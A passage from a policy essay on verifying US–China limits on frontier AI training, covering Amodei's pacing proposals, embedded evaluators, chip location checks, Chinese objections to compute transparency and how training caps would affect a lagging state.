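The levels also differ in how much each side would have to reveal. Both governments could agree to the biological weapons ban without admitting inspectors, and each could test whether the other's public models refused dangerous requests, though these tests would miss models that a company kept for internal use. The agreement would still be limits-first in form, but it would forbid something neither government has much reason to want. Tests before release would require foreigners either to have access to unreleased models or to trust someone else's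 results. The speed limit would require evidence of what AI systems were working on inside a company, which is among its most sensitive information.

Amodei offers the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model for the speed limit. The New Indian Express objects that those talks capped missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The objection holds if satellites are the only means of checking, but power sensors and network records would give more evidence. If the two governments followed the 1972 precedent, they would first limit what they could already see, probably large data centres or stocks of chips, and leave self-improvement for later.

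Amodei wants Washington to restrict China now rather than wait for it. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". He expects that widening this lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits. Chinese officials and state media treated the proposal as containment.

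The length of the lead helps explain why he combines a slowdown with export controls. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. But he also argues, in Bauschard's account, that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. A lead of six to nine months is too short for a delay of 12 to 24 months, so the plan requires either a larger lead or a Chinese slowdown.

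ChinaTalk gives a reason to doubt that constraint. Chinese companies follow American ones, so they would have less to follow if the Americans slowed down. If following saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold back each new model for another six, the Chinese would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement to regulate its companies. If so, Washington could get some of the safety benefits of a limit without inspecting China or admitting Chinese inspectors.

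Anthropic has begun with small limits of its own. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. None of this depends on China doing the same. Amodei's demand for verification therefore seems to apply to delays long enough to endanger the lead, and six weeks is too short to do that.

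Amodei still wants the United States to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi. He would thus have the United States impose one-sided restrictions now and agree to verified mutual limits later. Baruch proposed to keep the existing American advantage until inspection worked, whereas Amodei would first try to increase it.

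A company cannot commit the American government to any of this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors. His essays are better evidence of what the industry would tell an American negotiator than of what the negotiator would propose.

### Preparing verification through talks with China

The Institute for Progress offers a more detailed programme of preparation, with 23 recommended measures for the American government. It proposes that any slowdown be conditional. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move people and computing power to safety research or to wider use of existing models.

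Several recommendations concern verification. CAISI, the government's AI testing office, would lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments, run prize competitions and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. The United States would also use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

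Other recommendations would strengthen the American position whether or not an agreement followed. Intelligence agencies would develop their own ways to monitor computing abroad, and Congress would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking machines. The government would help companies stop distillation and draw up guidelines for protecting model weights from theft. IFP says that a longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage.

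An American government could adopt the whole list without deciding between verification-first and one-sided restriction. This makes the list politically easier to adopt, and adopting it would shorten the wait for a treaty if leaders later wanted one. But China would see the new export controls and intelligence collection immediately, while the offer of mutual verification would still consist of guidelines and experiments. To be believed, the government would need to say what it would disclose in return, which the recommendations on cooperation do not specify.

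### Would access for American evaluators extend to foreign inspectors?

Anthropic's embedded evaluators come from outside organisations such as METR, which tests frontier models. They are supposed to have desks, access badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of the internal teams that assess risk. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls their work the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. OpenAI has also committed to embedding outside evaluators.

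This would be much deeper access than a treaty inspector needs to count chips. It shows that companies can accept outsiders in sensitive places when they choose the outsiders, trust them to keep secrets and can expect courts to enforce a contract. None of these conditions would hold for an inspector from the Chinese government. Evaluators also help a company find its own failures, while a foreign inspector would be looking for reasons to accuse the United States of a violation.

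thezvi reports that AI companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, because protecting intellectual property makes such access expensive and inconvenient. If companies hesitate to show their methods to an American research group, they will be more reluctant to show them to a rival state.

Evaluators could still help indirectly if each country had its own evaluators check its companies and the two countries exchanged the findings. This would reveal fewer secrets than admitting foreigners, but each government would have to trust the other's evaluators, and Americans who expect China to cheat would not accept a Chinese office's report as proof. Embedded evaluators might be more useful as a rehearsal for international verification, since they and the companies have to work out which records show compliance and which can stay confidential.

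Public opposition would be another obstacle. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) objects even to coordinated limits, arguing that foreign governments could gain influence over what American AI systems may say. Visits by Chinese officials would give such critics something more concrete to oppose.

If a future American government wanted a training limit, it would probably ask for inventories from both countries before the limit took effect, since these would reveal more about China than about the United States. It would also want close checks inside Chinese data centres, but would prefer to verify American ones through workload attestation, without visitors. Until attestation was secure, it would have to either admit foreign inspectors or postpone the limit. It would probably postpone, unless an accident or a Chinese advance had made delay seem more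 dangerous than inspection.

The verifiable data centre that IFP proposes would be a low-risk way to test this forecast. If the site hosted no commercial models or classified work, Chinese engineers could examine it without learning much of value. If the American government refused even that visit while asking for one in China, it would be reversing the position it took in 1946.

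## Whether China would treat compute transparency as intelligence collection

If the United States asked China to count its chips, Chinese officials might well object that inspection is espionage, as Khrushchev did to McCloy in 1961. Soviet diplomats repeated the objection at the test-ban talks in Geneva the following year. Time reported that they called inspection "legalized espionage" and wanted an unpoliced halt to testing.

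### How far the Soviet charge was justified

Inspectors would have learned a great deal about targets. Khrushchev had boasted for years about his missiles, but very few of them could reach the United States, and a count would have shown that he was bluffing. On 21 September 1961, a day after Zorin and Stevenson reported their joint statement, American intelligence agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. A force that small, at fixed sites, might not have survived an attack by someone who knew where every launcher was.

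The charge also implied that the United States wanted inspectors in order to spy, and the U-2 flights give it some support. Eisenhower approved the U-2, a spy plane that could fly higher than Soviet fighters could reach, in November 1954, eight months before he proposed Open Skies. After the Soviet Union refused, CIA pilots photographed its territory without its consent from July 1956 until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. American officials evidently wanted to see Soviet bases whether or not anyone disarmed.

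The Soviets were right about what inspection would reveal, but only partly right about why the Americans wanted it. The disarmament proposals were not a pretext; the same photographs could help Eisenhower plan an attack, get warning of one or check an agreement. They also showed fewer Soviet bombers than the US Air Force had feared, which helped him resist demands for more American ones.

The most immediate danger of a chip inventory for China would be tighter export controls. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power. If Chinese companies registered those chips by serial number, American investigators could trace them to the dealers who had diverted them. The inventory would also show how many working chips Huawei was producing. China could therefore lose suppliers in peacetime by reporting its chips honestly, a risk with no close counterpart in the missile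 talks of 1961.

### Chinese thinking on nuclear transparency

Chinese nuclear policy already includes an argument that transparency favours the stronger side. The Chinese arms control scholars Li Bin and Wu Riqiang have linked China's secrecy about its arsenal to the survival of a small force. An attacker who does not know how many missiles China has, or where they are, can't be confident of destroying them all.

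Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each missile it can locate. A state with 20 missiles, all in known positions, would expect two to survive and would face a 12 percent chance that none did. If it hid five, those five would be sure to survive. A state with 1,000 missiles could publish every position and still expect 100 to survive.

The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) says transparency should be voluntary and each state should practise it according to its own conditions. It considers openness about "intentions and policies" the most useful kind, and cites China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. On disarmament, it asks the states with the largest arsenals to make deep, verifiable cuts before the others join the negotiations, so inspections would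 start with China's rivals.

Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, judged that China was never likely to disclose detailed information about its arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper gave only a limited explanation of the country's large nuclear build-up. According to McGuire, a former American official, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

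The argument about surviving an attack applies poorly to AI because large data centres are hard to hide and do most of their useful work before any war begins. The broader concern, that a stronger rival can do more with what it learns, applies better because the United States can use information about Chinese chips to cut off their supply.

The white paper also asserts that each state has jurisdiction over the information infrastructure and data on its territory, a principle it calls cyber sovereignty. A foreign device recording traffic in a Chinese data centre would conflict with this principle unless the Chinese government had agreed to it. The section on military AI supports an international framework and opposes stretching the concept of national security, but does not discuss disclosing chips or computing power.

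### The summons of NVIDIA in July 2025

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain possible *backdoors*, hidden ways into a device that bypass its normal security, in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. In the notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts considered NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, connected the summons to a location-verification bill that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May.

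NVIDIA said its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. The regulator published no evidence to the contrary, and the American bill was not law. Still, the prospect of location verification was enough for a Chinese agency to treat an American chip as a security risk.

Geopolitechs reports that ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned that foreign manufacturers might use backdoors to switch on microphones or collect data. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential positions use Chinese chips and operating systems.

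Other facts suggest Beijing also had commercial motives. The summons came about two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on H20 sales (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*). American officials had just called the chip outdated and said selling it would slow Huawei's growth. A state-linked social media account then called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", according to Notebookcheck, and only the last complaint concerned espionage.

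Foreign news reports also exaggerated how official one attack on NVIDIA was. They attributed the commentary "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Media Project found that the paper had not printed it. A young editor had posted it with a video on the paper's WeChat account, in a chatty style that the printed commentaries never use. China Media Project reads the post as an attempt to make NVIDIA uncomfortable, not as a statement by the leadership.

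By January 2026 the Chinese government had allowed three of the country's largest technology companies to buy NVIDIA's more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. It probably would not have done so if it thought every American chip was too dangerous to allow. But allowing American chips in commercial data centres is consistent with keeping them out of confidential offices, as the Ministry of State Security had recommended.

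### American bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act, the bill alluded to in the summons, may soon become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking machines. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

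Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that the committee's version of the act gives the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have reached countries such as China. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists visits to the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and electronic location checks among the acceptable methods, so the act could lead to either electronic devices or inspectors.

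An electronic location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the server sends its message, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but its owner cannot make it seem closer unless someone has copied the signing key.

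Location verification shows only roughly where a chip is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers some 3,300 square kilometres, about half the area of Shanghai. This is enough to show that a chip registered in Malaysia is in China, but not which building it is in. An analyst who also had satellite images could often narrow the location to a few large sites.

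NVIDIA has already begun to require something similar. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install NVIDIA's monitoring software. The software uses chips' operating data and network delays to estimate where they are, according to Tom's Hardware. The American government will be able to use the results in audits.

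Chinese officials have mostly objected to these measures on trade grounds. When the Senate took up the three bills in July 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. The foreign ministry called it economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

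None of these statements called location checks espionage. But the embassy was responding to three bills at once, and the other two would cut China off from chips and machines it wants to buy. The embassy may have focused its complaint on that greater harm.

### When a rival designs the chips

Chinese companies do much of their AI work on chips that an American company designed. If those chips had to report their location or work, a monitoring device designed by an adversary's engineers would already be inside Chinese data centres. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept its own missiles in its silos, and if inspectors had come, Soviet officers could have searched their equipment, escorted them around the base and sent them home.

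Chinese engineers could read a location function's software, record every message the chip sent, and route the messages through a Chinese computer that blocked everything except the agreed reply. But they could not prove that a processor with tens of billions of transistors had no hidden function. A hidden shutdown command might leave no trace until someone used it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group, has raised a similar worry about American chips, warning that a compulsory location function could create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. A Chinese official could share that concern without believing that NVIDIA was helping the CIA.

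In March 2026 NVIDIA's industry association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a claim by Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, that NVIDIA representatives had told him the company could track its chips. The story gives Chinese officials a reason to discount NVIDIA's public assurances, although being able to add a tracking function does not prove that the company has hidden one.

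If China switched to Huawei chips, its officials would no longer worry that the chips revealed too much, but Americans would suspect the chips of underreporting, since a Chinese designer could build them to sign false reports. Separate sensors that both sides had built or taken apart would be easier to trust than either country's chips.

### What Chinese law would require

The regulator based its summons on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which all let officials question a company when they find a significant security risk. Fines under these provisions are at most 500,000 yuan, a small sum for a company of NVIDIA's size, but a formal cybersecurity review can do far more damage. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying from it.

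China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The state secrets law covers scientific and technological matters as well as military ones, so officials could classify the capacity or workload of an important data centre. A Chinese company that sent chip records to an American export-control office might therefore break the law even if the records showed no wrongdoing.

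These laws bind companies much more than they bind the government. Beijing could approve a disclosure, declassify a figure or write an exception into a treaty, as it has already done for chemical plants. Chinese law makes companies very unlikely to cooperate with an American check on their own initiative, but it is little guide to what the government might accept in an agreement.

### Inspections that China already accepts

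China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member, according to China's State Council Information Office. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial plants. The total averages about 25 inspections a year since the convention took effect in 1997. It is high partly because China has a large chemical industry, with the most declared plants of any member, but it shows that China does not generally refuse to let foreign inspectors into places with commercial secrets.

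China has also accepted some safeguards on its civil nuclear industry, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require recognised nuclear powers to do so. Under an agreement in force since 1989, China provides a list of civilian facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency may choose which to inspect. The agency's inspectors therefore do not visit weapons plants or search for undeclared ones.

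The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies more on instruments than on visiting inspectors. China signed it in 1996, and since December 2016 the treaty's organisation has certified six Chinese stations. Five detect earth tremors or radioactive particles, and the sixth, certified at Kunming in August 2025, detects very low-frequency sound. The stations help to detect explosions anywhere in the world, including in China. This is a cautious precedent, because certification started 20 years after China signed the treaty and China has not ratified it.

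China supports stronger verification of a biological weapons ban than the United States does. The white paper calls for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, the kind of agreement that Washington rejected in 2001. Beijing may risk little by supporting it as long as Washington is likely to refuse, just as Washington risked little by demanding inspections in the 1950s. The chemical inspections are stronger evidence of China's willingness to accept inspection because they took place.

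An American check on Chinese data centres would lack several features that made these inspections acceptable. The chemical convention subjects American plants to inspection too, and its inspectors work for an international organisation, not a rival government. They spend most of their time at declared sites of low military sensitivity. Members can demand a visit to any suspect site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. China's record is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a search for hidden facilities.

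An international inspectorate for AI would be difficult to arrange because the United States and China disagree about who should oversee it. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) lists the role of the United Nations among the two countries' main disputes. China wants the United Nations at the centre, while the Trump administration has rejected centralised international control. Beijing might therefore find UN inspectors the easiest to accept, while Washington might least want to create them. Reciprocal visits by the two countries' own inspectors, as under the INF Treaty, would avoid that dispute but would again give each country's officials access to the other's facilities.

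Guaranteeing that inspectors saw little sensitive information would also be harder at a computing cluster than at a chemical plant, because Chinese clusters, like American ones, could do both commercial and military work. China could keep military work in separate buildings and declare only the commercial ones, but then the United States would ask what the undeclared buildings were for.

### Which disclosures would draw the objection

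The forecasts in the table assume that China sees some benefit in the accompanying limit, since it would otherwise have little reason to disclose anything.

| Disclosure | If only China disclosed, to the United States | If both countries disclosed under the same rules |
|---|---|---|
| List of large data centres | Protest, though satellites already show many of the sites | Probably acceptable |
| Chip inventory | Refusal, because it would expose smuggled chips | Possible if nobody could use it to enforce export controls |
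| Location verification | Refusal, with the charge of backdoors | Possible with devices that Chinese engineers had examined |
| Power readings | Refusal | Possible at commercial sites |
| Network taps | Refusal | Doubtful, because the devices copy data |
| Workload attestation | Refusal if it relied on American chips | Possible once both sides could test the hardware |
| On-site inspection | Refusal | Possible at declared commercial sites, unlikely at military ones |

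China might prefer inspectors to electronic checks, even if American negotiators offered the checks as a gentler alternative. An inspector counting machines in a commercial data center would learn more than a chip's location signal accurate to 20 miles could reveal. But Chinese officials could cover equipment, choose the inspector's route and watch the inspector leave, whereas the foreign-designed chip sending the signal would stay in the building. China has accepted hundreds of visits to chemical plants, yet reacted sharply to the mere possibility of a tracking function in chips.

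Serial numbers could also decide the outcome. A register that listed only the number and type of chips at each site would still let others calculate China's capacity, and would be much less useful for tracing smugglers. It would also make it harder to notice that someone had moved the same chips from one inspected site to the next.

### Telling fear from bargaining

A government that fears spying and one that wants better terms may raise the same objections to compute transparency. The American government faced this ambiguity in 2024, at the only official AI talks it had held with China by then. McGuire reports that Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

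A Chinese demand for looser export controls looks like bargaining, and *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) advises American officials to walk away from talks if that is all China wants from them. But a government that sincerely feared disclosure could make the same demand, because export controls are the reason disclosing a chip inventory would be dangerous to China.

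An offer could help show whether China's fears are real or exaggerated to obtain chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a limit on training would give China 4 units of benefit and an inventory would do it 6 units of harm, mostly because American investigators would use the inventory to find smuggled chips. China would refuse. If the United States then credibly promised not to use the inventory to find them, the harm might fall to 2 and China would accept. If China had exaggerated its fears, the harm would have been 2 from the start, and it would probably keep refusing until someone offered it chips. To distinguish these cases, the offer has to reduce the harm from disclosure without adding a reward. The promise would be hard to make credible because Congress could later order investigators to use the data.

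Technical talks would provide further evidence of whether espionage is China's real objection. If Chinese engineers asked who held a chip's signing keys, how its software was updated and whether they could test a sample, their government would be trying to solve a security problem. If it rejected every design, including those that used devices built in China or left the readings with a neutral body, it would probably be objecting to something other than espionage.

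China's own chip purchases may be the most reliable guide to whether its security concerns are sincere, because avoiding foreign chips can leave it with less computing power. If China kept banning foreign chips in military and state computing even when Huawei could not supply enough replacements, the ban would be hard to explain as a negotiating tactic. Restrictions that appeared when Huawei needed customers and disappeared when chips were scarce would look like industrial policy.

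The evidence so far suggests that China has a real fear about confidential sites but is more willing to negotiate over commercial ones. The Ministry of State Security addressed its warning to people in sensitive posts, and the H200 approvals went to technology companies. China would therefore probably call an American-run system espionage whichever motive was stronger, but it might drop the charge if the same rules covered commercial data centres in both countries.

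## Whether a state that is behind gains from limits on training

If China opened its data centres to foreign checks, it would want something in return, and most of that would have to come from the training limit itself. If the Cold War pattern held, China would want the limit early, just as the Soviet Union wanted an early ban on atomic bombs in 1946, when it had none to give up. But training limits vary more than a ban on bombs does, and some would restrict only the leader while others would keep the state that is behind in second place.

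### Four limits and a tenfold gap

Suppose the leader can complete a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP by using all its AI chips for 90 days, and the laggard can complete one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same way. These numbers are invented, and the gap is somewhat wider than the real one between the United States and China.

| Limit | What the leader gives up | What the laggard gives up | Ratio of largest 90-day runs |
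|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^27 FLOP on one run | Runs above a fifth of its maximum | Nothing yet | 2 to 1 |
| Freeze on chip stocks | Growth | Growth | 10 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling on chip stocks, at the laggard's level | Nine-tenths of its chips, and growth | Growth | 1 to 1 |
| Cap of 10^26 FLOP on one run | Runs above 2 percent of its maximum | Runs above 20 percent of its maximum | 1 to 1, but 10 to 1 after breakout |

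The laggard gains most from the cap of 10^27, because it can go on training its largest models until its capacity doubles. This cap also puts most of the burden of inspection on the leader. An inventory of the laggard's chips would be enough to show that they could not reach the cap in less than 180 days. The leader could reach it in 18 days, so it would have to show what its chips had been used for. A laggard offered this cap would therefore have good reason to ask for limits first.

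Under a cap on the size of training runs, the leader would still keep some of its advantage, because in 90 days it could complete five runs at the cap while the laggard completed half of one. The laggard might also lose a source of ideas, since a slower leader would produce fewer advances for it to follow.

Whether a freeze on chip stocks helps the laggard depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. Suppose it expects that, without an agreement, the leader's stock would grow to 2.5 times its current size in a year and its own to 1.5 times. The gap would widen from ten to one to about 17 to one, and a freeze would prevent that. If the laggard instead expected its stock to quadruple while the leader's grew at the same rate as before, the gap would narrow to about six to one, and a freeze would stop it from catching up. China's small share of chip production makes the first forecast more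 plausible for the next few years, but Chinese officials may be more optimistic about their factories than foreign analysts are.

The two sides would disagree about how to calculate cuts in chip stocks. A 30 percent cut, the figure in the American outline of April 1962, would leave the leader with 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP and the laggard with 3.5 × 10^26, so the leader would still have ten times as much. The laggard would therefore ask for equal totals and the leader for equal percentages. But equal totals would make the laggard more dependent on inspection. If both sides were limited to the laggard's current total and the leader secretly kept another tenth of its original chips, it would have twice as many as the laggard.

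The cap of 10^26 would stop both states from training their largest models but leave their hardware in place. If the agreement collapsed, the leader could train a 10^27 model in 18 days, while the laggard would need 180. The leader could also cheat more easily. A secret 90-day run at twice the cap would occupy 40 percent of the laggard's chips but only 4 percent of the leader's, which the leader might hide among ordinary commercial work. Under this cap, a laggard would have good reason to want inspectors in the leader's data centres before it stopped its own training, which is the reverse of the Soviet position in 1946.

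### Two opposed readings of Beijing's interest

American critics of an AI agreement disagree about whether China wants one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, argue that Beijing strongly favours international AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that China is behind in models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. The second is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party makes sure Chinese companies do not.

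The argument about slowing others is sound for a limit like the 10^27 cap, but the argument about cheating has much less support. Dodge and Hochberg compare China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union, and accuse China of evading trade agreements, but they cite no evidence that it plans to break an AI agreement. They also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a hacking campaign without any change that an inspector could count. This is a serious objection to rules about how people use models, but a weaker one to limits on training or chips, because inspectors can count chips and a large training run occupies many of them for weeks.

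McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and on AI policy towards China at the White House, says China believes it can close an eight-month gap and expects it to reject anything that would meaningfully prevent that. If the gap became wide and kept growing, and Chinese leaders saw American AI as a profound danger to their security, they would value even modest limits on the United States. China would then have little leverage. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models would detect a violation and that the United States would retaliate.

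McGuire sees three ways to reach an agreement. The United States could loosen export controls, let China catch up and trust it to behave. It could tighten the controls until its lead reached 18 or 24 months, which he recommends. Or it could wait for an AI disaster to push the two countries into an agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis did with nuclear weapons. The first American–Soviet agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing came within nine months of that crisis, but China has not had a comparable scare over AI.

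The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different limits. Dodge and Hochberg consider a limit that slows the leader, or one that China can evade. McGuire considers one that would keep China at its current level. A government that hopes to catch up could want the cap of 10^27 and refuse the freeze. Both readings also lead to the same advice, to restrict China's access to chips.

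The history fits McGuire's forecast only in part. The Soviet Union refused a freeze on missiles while it was well behind and accepted one only after it had caught up in launchers. China's demand that the largest nuclear arsenals shrink first is closer to what he describes. But China has not offered to limit its own forces in return, so a wide gap might lead it to negotiate only over American restraint.

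### What Chinese officials and newspapers replied to Amodei

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the leading American companies to slow down, which should have appealed to a government that wanted its rivals to do so. But he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China. The Chinese replies were to both requests, so they are imperfect evidence of Chinese views on the slowdown alone.

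Accounts in English disagree about who in China replied to the essay. The blogger Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Stan attributes a comment on it to China's commerce ministry. According to Chinese and wire reports, the Foreign Ministry gave the government's answer, and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* used the Cold War phrase.

At a press conference on 14 September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about calls by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk to slow frontier development, and about Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo took no position on whether AI should develop more slowly. According to *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, he said that everyone should help to make AI open, inclusive and beneficial, and that spreading "threat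 narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. An Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), translated the phrase about narratives more sharply as "fearmongering".

The next day, the ministry also called for a global framework with broad consensus and said that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone, according to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. This is an objection to Amodei's order of steps, in which American companies and then democracies agree among themselves before they approach China. It does not show how China would respond to a slowdown it had helped negotiate.

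*Global Times* was blunter, accusing Amodei on 13 September of hiding measures to contain China inside an appeal for safety, as 聯合新聞網 relates. It listed the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines, the action against distillation and the tighter protection of model weights, according to 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría"*, and called the approach hypocritical and short-sighted. The commentary conceded that fast progress in AI risks a loss of control, but argued that controlling the pace is meaningless if China and its companies are shut out. Two days later the paper accused Amodei of pursuing Anthropic's commercial interests. *Global Times* belongs to the *People's Daily*, so its commentaries show what the Party is willing to have printed, but they do not commit the government to a negotiating position.

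On 9 September, three days before Amodei published his essay, China's Ministry of Commerce answered American accusations about distillation in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Stan may have had a separate comment in mind, but the other reports of the government's reply mention only the Foreign Ministry.

On 13 September the regulator that had summoned NVIDIA published a more revealing essay, unrelated to Amodei, by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. According to 14ymedio, Chen described AI as a new arena of great-power rivalry and wanted closer supervision of data, algorithms and computing infrastructure. The Korea Times reports that he also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back other countries' innovation, and warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system and critical infrastructure.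 The essay is some evidence for McGuire's view that Beijing thinks about AI mainly as a contest. It also suggests that at least one senior official already sees foreign AI as the kind of danger that McGuire thinks would make China negotiate.

Chinese diplomacy earlier in 2026 focused on who makes the rules for AI. In May Xi and Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In June a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and should not slide into confrontation (China Daily, 2026). She promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. In July Xi gave a speech in Shanghai whose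 title called for a "just and equitable system" of AI governance, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

None of these statements proposes a cap on training or a ceiling on chips. This is a problem for Dodge and Hochberg, who infer a strong preference for arms control partly from China's 2025 plan for global AI governance. They describe the plan's contents as cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, in a section that they disclose Anthropic's Claude largely drafted. Technology sharing would help a state that is behind move faster without slowing the leader. If Beijing had wanted above all to delay American companies, it could have praised Amodei's proposed slowdown and ignored the rest of his essay. It did not, though it may have seen little to gain because Trump was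 already rejecting the idea.

McGuire's reading is better supported, because the newspaper objected mostly to export controls, the subject that Chinese diplomats had raised in 2024. But the lack of any mention of a training limit doesn't mean that China had refused one, since no American official had offered it one.

Some Chinese experts are more specific than their government. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures could have a legitimate basis in security and intellectual property, but would become competition policy if officials judged them by whether they delayed China. He suggested starting with limited, verifiable risks that neither country wants. Zhu Feida of Singapore Management University said China takes model safety seriously but objects when others treat its progress as a threat.

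China's response to a proposed freeze on chip stocks would test the two American readings of China better than anything said in September. Dodge and Hochberg would expect China to accept the freeze, resist inspectors and cheat, while McGuire would expect China to refuse the freeze as long as it hoped to catch up. If China accepted both the freeze and the inspectors, both readings would be wrong.

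### A race in which each side can pause

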